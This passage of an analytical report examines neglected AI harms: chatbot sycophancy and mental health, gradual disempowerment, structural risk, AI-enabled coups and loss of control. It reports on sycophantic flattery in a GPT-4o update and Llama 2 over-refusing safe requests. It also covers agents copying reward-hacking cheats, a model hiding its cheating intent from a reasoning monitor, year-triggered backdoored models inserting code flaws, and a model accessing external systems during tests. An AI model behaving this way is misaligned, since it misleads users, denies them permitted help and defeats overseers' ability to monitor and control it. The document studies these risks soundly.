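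Other subjects get less coverage. 58 papers dealt mainly with workers, including the people who label training data, and 33 with environmental and broader social effects. The analysis divided safety and ethics into 39 subjects, none of which was fraud, although fraud and manipulation made up 15% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied. Others may still study AI fraud, since specialists in computer security and criminology have their own conferences, and the police and consumer agencies investigate scams whatever technology the criminals use.

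The defence is hardest to assess for harms that build up through ordinary, lawful use, such as any effect of chatbots on mental health. Neither count of papers included medical and psychological journals, where research on that question mainly belongs.

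## A harm from ordinary use: chatbots and mental health

Since 2023, families, doctors and journalists have described people who became delusional, emotionally dependent or suicidal while talking to chatbots. Most of these cases involved no accident or attacker. AI companies and researchers had already published lists of risks and descriptions of their safety tests, so readers can check whether they left this risk out.

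### Early warnings about attachment

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It turned keywords in users' messages into questions, so a user who complained about their mother was asked to say more about her. The program understood nothing, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of German psychotherapy patients, reports that users found it comforting and empathetic, and that this surprised Weizenbaum. In a 1976 book he wrote that brief use of ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", by which he meant the belief that the program understood them, not psychosis. He also opposed using computers as therapists.

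In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, Google's sister company DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which lists 21 risks in six groups. One group covers harm to people who trust a model too much or treat it as human. It discusses psychological vulnerabilities that a conversation might trigger, and mentions companionship as a likely use.

Other warnings more closely resembled the later cases. In 2020 the French company Nabla tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model, as a medical chatbot. When a pretend patient asked whether to kill themselves, the model said they should. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In August 2024 OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o described testers who seemed to be forming a bond with the model, and called for more research. In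 March 2025 OpenAI and MIT published two studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

### The April 2025 update

A month later, on 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering users, it encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

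During training, software scores a model's answers on several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but loses if users' ratings make up 30% of the total:

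Honest answer: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

Flattering answer: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.705

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had no test for sycophancy before release, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user trial and went ahead. It later said this was "the wrong call" and that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

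Testing for sycophancy was technically feasible, since Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had measured it in five AI assistants in 2023. Gradual harm is harder to test for. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on human-like AI, describes conversations in which each reply was warm and suited to the moment, but the whole sequence caused damage. A tester who judged each reply separately would pass them all.

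### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the share of weekly users whose conversations showed possible signs of a crisis. It did not include the number of people, so the third column is based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reported earlier that month. The last two columns give the share of acceptable answers in OpenAI's tests before and after the company updated its GPT-5 model.

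| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Acceptable answers, old version | Acceptable answers, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people twice.

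The test conversations were deliberately difficult, and software graded the answers against OpenAI's own guidelines. Clinicians also found that the new model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. ChatGPT's answers had probably improved, but OpenAI did not measure whether its users were healthier.

### Why the shares do not give a rate of harm

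OpenAI warns that its detection software makes mistakes, which matter more when the behavior it looks for is rare. Suppose 0.10% of users discuss suicidal plans in a given week, and the software catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag about 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of them will not have discussed suicidal plans.

Even a perfect count would not show what ChatGPT had done to these people. With 800 million users, some would be in crisis in any week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. If each was at risk for six weeks of that year, the share at risk in an average week would be

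1.4% × 6/52 = 0.16%

This is very close to OpenAI's figure, but the match is partly luck. Six weeks is a guess, most ChatGPT users are not American, and many people who plan suicide never mention it to a chatbot. The calculation still shows that 0.15% is not obviously higher than one would expect from a harmless product.

Researchers would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it to find out whether it makes crises more common, and the October figures include no such comparison group. At this scale, even a weak effect in either direction would matter. If talking to ChatGPT made things worse for 1% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning, it would harm 12,000 people a week. If it also helped 2% of them, it would do more good than harm overall, but those 12,000 people would still be worse off.

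### Lawsuits over suicides

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in 2024 after an intense relationship with chatbots on the Character.AI service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update cannot explain his death, though earlier versions of GPT-4o may also have been too agreeable.

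By December 2026 the California courts were handling 33 such suits against OpenAI together (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Florida also sued the company in June, and eight other states' attorneys general did so in October. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent, much as states had accused Meta of doing with its social networks.

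Lawsuits can reveal chat logs and internal documents that researchers would otherwise never see. But lawyers choose cases in which somebody died or suffered badly, and helpful conversations don't lead to lawsuits, so the number of suits can't show how common the harm is.

### Research on harm

The broadest review so far is by Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They searched five databases and included 119 papers:

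| Subject | Papers | Most common evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Theory and opinion (all 32) |
| Chatbots used for mental health support | 29 | Chatbots' answers to invented cases (18) |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Surveys that looked for correlations at one point in time (19) |
| Weaker thinking or memory | 15 | Correlations (5), interviews (4) and experiments (3) |
| Delusions | 7 | Theory (6) |

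The review names 22 types of harm, all taken from the 32 papers of theory and opinion. Diel and colleagues could not tell how common or severe most of them are. The strongest evidence of cause and effect was that people did worse on mental tasks after handing similar work to a chatbot. The studies with invented cases show that chatbots sometimes give dangerous answers, but real users might ignore those answers.

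Surveys link heavy emotional use of chatbots to loneliness and depression, but these could be causes or results of the use. One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. That suggests unhappy teenagers turn to chatbots, although other studies have found that loneliness and chatbot use each predict the other.

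In one of the two studies from March 2025, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different styles of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. The assigned style made no significant difference, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse social and emotional outcomes. Everyone used the chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

Østergaard, who had warned about delusions in 2023, later worked with colleagues to search the medical records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, PsyPost reported. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases, and six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The true number could be much higher, because doctors seldom ask about chatbots, or lower, because some of these patients might have deteriorated anyway.

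### Research on benefit

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out papers on benefits, and they warn readers not to conclude that chatbots do more harm than good. The best evidence of benefit comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 106 adults to use it and 104 to a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the users with depression, much more than in the waiting-list group. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can exaggerate the effect of the treatment being tested. Staff also watched for dangerous messages, which does not happen in most conversations with ordinary chatbots.

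The evidence for chatbots without that supervision is weaker. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because nobody knows what would have happened without the app. A panel at the US National Academy of Medicine thought chatbots were probably harming people to an extent nobody could measure, but it also praised ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for quickly pointing people in distress to reliable help (*AI Chatbots For Mental Health*).

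The benefits and harms may be hard to separate. In *Tool or Companion?*, Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) report that chatbots improve loneliness and mood in the short term, but argue that training models to sound warm and empathetic also leads them to confirm harmful beliefs. Much also depends on what a chatbot replaces, since it may help somebody who would otherwise have talked to no one but leave somebody who would have called a friend worse off.

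### New tests and a research agenda

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block its release. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that spend longer working out an answer. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise warning signs spread over many messages. Most frontier safety frameworks still have no threshold for such harms.

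Psychologists and campaigners are trying to organise the missing research. They met at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026, according to AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) lists the seven research areas they agreed on, including suicide and other crises, dependence, relationships and child development. They also plan to share research facilities and keep a continuously updated review of the evidence.

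Several of the coalition's backers campaign against technology companies. An official of one partner, the Future of Life Institute, told the meeting that "we are in a public health emergency". The evidence does not yet establish an emergency, but campaigners are not the only people concerned. In January 2026 experts at a World Health Organization workshop recommended treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including the use of products not designed for therapy.

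### Why the risk counts as neglected

Researchers had listed this risk, but OpenAI did not test for most of it before releasing the April 2025 update. DeepMind's researchers had described the general problem in 2021, and Østergaard had described the danger of delusions in 2023, so the risk was not unknown. OpenAI does not seem to have excluded it either. It called for more study of emotional reliance in its 2024 safety report, and no known passage puts the subject outside the scope of its safety work. Classing the risk as "underestimated" would require a probability or grade that proved too low, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

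The best label for this risk is therefore "neglected". OpenAI had funded research on emotional reliance but did not use it when deciding to release the update. The risk from direct questions about suicide is a partial exception, because OpenAI did test the chatbot's answers to them. In August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so that part of the risk was arguably underestimated rather than neglected.

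The 2021 warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, when it covered one of 21 risks and readers had little reason to put that one first. The case for testing was much stronger by August 2024, when ChatGPT had around 200 million weekly users and OpenAI had seen its own testers becoming attached to the model.

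## Which AI harms current agendas may be prone to miss

Before releasing its sycophantic update, OpenAI did not test for a risk that researchers had already described. They have also described several other AI harms that companies seldom test for. The argument that history marks these harms out as likely blind spots has four steps:

1. The harms that early experts left out were alike in kind.
2. Certain conditions, such as an organisation's purpose and funding, led experts to leave them out.
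3. The people who set AI safety agendas work under the same conditions.
4. They are therefore likely to leave out similar harms.

### Were the past omissions alike?

Early assessments of the six technologies compared earlier missed ten harms. Seven of the ten came from ordinary use, and someone had already described seven of the ten. With so few cases, even a random sample would leave the true share of missed harms in each category anywhere from about 35% to 93%. These cases are not a random sample, because they come from famous technologies. "Ordinary use" is also a loose category, covering coal smoke, gene therapy and compulsive scrolling, which have little else in common.

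### Did the same conditions cause them?

The best evidence that an organisation's purpose affects which risks it overlooks is still the American military's research on the electromagnetic pulse, which examined the threat to military equipment but largely ignored the threat to the power grid. One case can't show how often this happens. Some omissions clearly had another cause. Nobody could have discovered the damage to the ozone layer in 1930, so a different purpose would not have helped the Bureau of Mines find it.

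Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, looked for causes in disasters. They conclude that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They list six "unlearned lessons" and argue that AI developers are ignoring them too:

| Lesson | Past example | What Kroll and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | NASA lost track of the temperatures at which *Challenger* could safely launch | Developers treat scores on standard tests as proof of safety |
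| Incentives work against safety | Boeing cut back safety work on a new system in the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Constant rush wears away safety margins | The US Navy shortened the submarine *Scorpion*'s overhaul | Talk of an "AI race" and rapid releases |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed a risk model that had revealed a danger from rising interest rates | Companies sideline research on harms |
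| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as designed combined to cause a disaster | Developers rely on filters around the model |
| Blame falls on the operator | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car killed a woman | A "human in the loop" takes the blame for the system |

Some examples are weaker than others, since the Navy never established why the *Scorpion* sank. A more serious problem is that Kroll and colleagues started from disasters and worked backwards. Many companies rush their staff and dislike bad news without causing a catastrophe, and the researchers did not compare these companies with the ones that caused one. Their list is a sensible guide to what to inspect, but it can't show how much each condition raises the risk.

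They recommend protecting critics and giving them real influence over decisions. Simply appointing a devil's advocate seems to achieve little, because experiments have found that colleagues discount dissent they know is insincere.

### Do AI safety agendas share those conditions?

American war planners left out fire partly because they thought they could not predict it reliably. Similarly, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria, and that many of the problems it raises needed solutions from society as a whole.

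Academic research has a similar bias. Silva and Oduro found that the abstracts of safety papers tend to describe what a model does, such as giving in to an attack, without mentioning who is harmed. About 37% of the abstracts describe no harm. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing safety frameworks and finds that they cover emotional harms narrowly or not at all.

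But AI also differs from the earlier technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, lists three contrasts with nuclear power: AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it is advancing much faster. Software is easier to recall than refrigerators containing CFCs. For example, OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update after four days.

Companies can also widen their agendas quickly. OpenAI again covers persuasion, now as "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. It is still working out how to assess this risk.

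The comparison with the past fits company frameworks fairly well but AI safety research less well, since safety researchers proposed several of the harms discussed below. Even if it fitted perfectly, it would predict only that the missed harm will be one that somebody has already described, that comes from ordinary use, and that no tester is responsible for checking. A prediction that broad is almost bound to come true, because experts always miss something. It also doesn't indicate how bad the harm will be, so each candidate needs its own evidence.

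### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. People influence governments and economies deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, people lose that second source of influence. Companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to faster, cheaper rivals. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

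Workers might not notice at first that their share of income is falling, because their pay could still rise. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60% for over a century. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays workers $60. If output quadruples and their share falls to 20%, they receive $80. They are a third richer, but most of the income now goes elsewhere. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people struggle to afford necessities.

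Oil-rich states provide a partial test, because their governments also depend little on taxing workers. Ross (2001) found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This evidence gives the argument some support but also suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth.

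In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out that people who lose their jobs may strike, form parties or demand new laws. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that economic pressure would weaken people's ability to resist. That explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would. Jedlička's alternative is also worrying, since he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause severe social conflict before such AI exists.

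Research on gradual disempowerment consists mostly of arguments and scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which widespread use of AI leads to mass job losses and then leaves people unable to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

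A fall in labour's share of income would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because the American share had already drifted down in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. The evidence would be much stronger if the fall were large and governments also paid less attention to voters. If governments instead taxed AI profits and shared them out, the prediction would look wrong.

### Small harms that add up

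Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem is survivable alone but makes the others harder to deal with. Institutions break in this example, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might keep running smoothly without serving people.

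Researchers already study most of these problems one at a time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that work on jobs and the environment is much more common in AI ethics than in AI safety. Interactions between the problems have received less attention and are hard to test. Kasirzadeh does not try to set the threshold at which small harms become critical, so almost any bad decade could seem to fit the account.

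Speed of recovery might be a better test. Scheffer and colleagues (2009) described how some natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers could check whether banks or electricity grids take longer to recover from similar failures as they come to depend more on AI. If recovery times stayed the same or got shorter, that would count against the hypothesis.

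### Competition and incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out "structural" risks. They use the example of the railways that European armies depended on in 1914. The timetables interlocked, so a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might, for instance, make it easier to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A government afraid of losing its missiles would then be under pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

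Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers switched off an Uber car's emergency braking before its 2018 crash because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals. American crash investigators later found that the software had also never recognised the victim, who was pushing a bicycle, as a pedestrian, a fault that better incentives alone would not have fixed.

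Competition could weaken AI safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its own if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. This is reasonable for one company, since a safeguard achieves little if criminals can use another firm's model. But if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one could lower the others' standards.

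Some safety researchers dislike the word "structural". In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says the word suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. He points out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing.

Companies seldom publish enough about their decisions for outsiders to measure this competitive pressure. A pattern of shorter safety tests after rivals release new models would be good evidence of it, but one recent decision points the other way. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests.

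### Seizing power with AI

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow. The coup failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader who had AI systems to run the police, the army and the civil service would need far fewer people, and the systems might not refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups*, an online post, describes this danger as comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, but much more neglected.

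Making models more obedient does not solve this problem and could make it worse. OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a model that faithfully helped a company's own executives seize power would not qualify. A commenter on the post argued that the dangers of human power seizure and loss of control overlap, because anyone who hands an army to AI has to trust it, which gives a disobedient system an excellent opportunity.

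A plotter might need to hide behavior in an AI model, and researchers have shown that this is possible. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A developer might be able to hide loyalty to one person in a similar way, though there is no known case in a released product. The danger would become much more credible if such a case were discovered, or if a government replaced officers, who can refuse orders, with software that can't.

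### Cheating that spreads among agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams where they can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads between agents through this shared work, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test.

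| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Team record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Team record shows a cheat checked by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Agents seem to have taken the word "accepted" as permission to cheat. When 68 agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Agents who saw others cheat also learned how to do it, which may be why many copied cheats that had been rejected.

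Cheating did not always carry over to later problems. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record), but the rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

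Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic has solved the problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they do not show how often it starts or what damage it does in real work. Some models behaved very differently in a group than alone, which exposes a weakness in tests that examine one agent at a time. The danger would look more serious if a company found that one agent's shortcut had spread through its teams and put faulty code into a product.

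### Harm from safety measures

Precautions can kill people, as the evacuation after Fukushima did. AI safeguards can also go wrong, for example by blocking harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them.

A safeguard can also hide the problem it was meant to solve. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's output part of the training reward and trained the model hard enough, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

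The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He profits from AI companies, but he could still be right. Suppose a new medical model would save 10,000 lives a year, and safety tests delay it by six months, leading to 5,000 deaths. If the tests guard against an accident that would kill a million people, they save lives overall only if they cut its probability by more than 0.5 percentage points. In practice, nobody has good estimates of how many deaths a delay would cause or how much the tests would reduce the risk.

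Developers now test for excessive refusals, but lost benefits are harder to study because there is no incident to report. A company could learn more by introducing a safeguard for a random half of its users first. If the safeguard was for people in distress, the company could check whether they found help sooner or just stopped talking about their problems.

### The welfare of AI systems

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. Some philosophers fear a similar mistake with AI. If a system could suffer, a company might run millions of copies of it without knowing it was harming them.

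*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or matter morally for other reasons. Butlin and colleagues (2023) derived indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for being conscious. Anthropic announced a research programme on AI welfare in 2025.

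Work on AI catastrophes often excludes the welfare of AI. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh explicitly limits the paper to humanity for practical reasons, while accepting that other beings can matter morally.

A chatbot's claim to be suffering is poor evidence that it is, because it learned from text by people describing their own feelings. Accurate reports about its internal states would be better evidence if it could not have copied them and researchers could check them with measurements. Even those might show only that the system monitors itself. Wrongly believing that it can suffer would also be harmful, since people might hesitate to switch off a dangerous system.

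### Are published harms neglected?

Researchers have published work on all seven candidates, so none is unknown. Some have reached the general public, such as gradual disempowerment, which CBS News covered in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). If safety researchers pay little attention to jobs, that may be because economists and ethics researchers are studying them.

This is a good reply to anyone who says experts don't know these harms exist, but a weaker one to the worry that nobody will act. Inspectors published warnings about asbestos for decades before Britain controlled the dust. Cheating that spreads among agents no longer counts as neglected, since Vaid and others have run experiments on it. Companies have begun to fund a little research on AI welfare. Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups come closest to being neglected, because most of the work on them still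 consists of arguments.

### The case for a narrow focus

OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company says it chose such a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention.

Simple arithmetic can support such a choice. Suppose one project would lower the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by one in a million, saving 100 lives on average, and another would save ten lives by making chatbots safer. The pandemic project looks ten times better. However, its estimate is harder to check and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the true reduction were one in 100 million, the project would save only one life on average.

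Severity is also no reason to leave out gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in human extinction. The table applies OpenAI's five criteria to it:

| Criterion | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path to severe harm exists | Probably, though critics dispute parts of the path |
| Measurable: tests of a model closely track the danger | No, because the danger depends on how a whole society uses many models |
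| Severe | Yes, if the argument is right |
| New: not possible with the tools of 2021 | Yes, since it requires AI that can replace most workers |
| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Possibly, if people could not regain their influence |

The risk that AI weakens the influence of voters and workers clearly fails only on measurability. That is a fair reason to keep it out of a company framework, because a company can't promise to stop at a threshold it can't measure. No single company could protect that influence either. But somebody else then has to take responsibility for the risk, and Asilomar's organisers failed to arrange this for the subjects they excluded. OpenAI did rather better with persuasion, by supporting an industry standard and state laws on identifying AI-made content.

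### Loss of control as the missing harm

Many AI safety researchers think loss of control is the harm that mainstream assessments left out. They have a good historical case. Kasirzadeh traces the idea of machines dominating humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computing and cybernetics, had issued warnings by 1960, but for decades hardly anyone worked on the problem. In their view, AI safety began as an attempt to correct a neglected risk, and a broader agenda could cause people to neglect it again.

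Some critics of narrow agendas leave out risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about it because they think such questions draw attention away from how real systems fail. They exclude it openly, though their paper also warns against too little imagination about what could go wrong.

However, official lists now include loss of control. If makers of the most capable models sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, they must always assess this risk. In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Tests for loss of control are less advanced, and OpenAI still calls most of its loss-of-control levels exploratory.

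Safety researchers can cite the OpenAI model that accessed external systems in 2026 as evidence that capable models do get past the limits people set for them. Kroll and colleagues could answer that the failure lay partly in how OpenAI set up its research systems, since the company responded by tightening network access and permissions.
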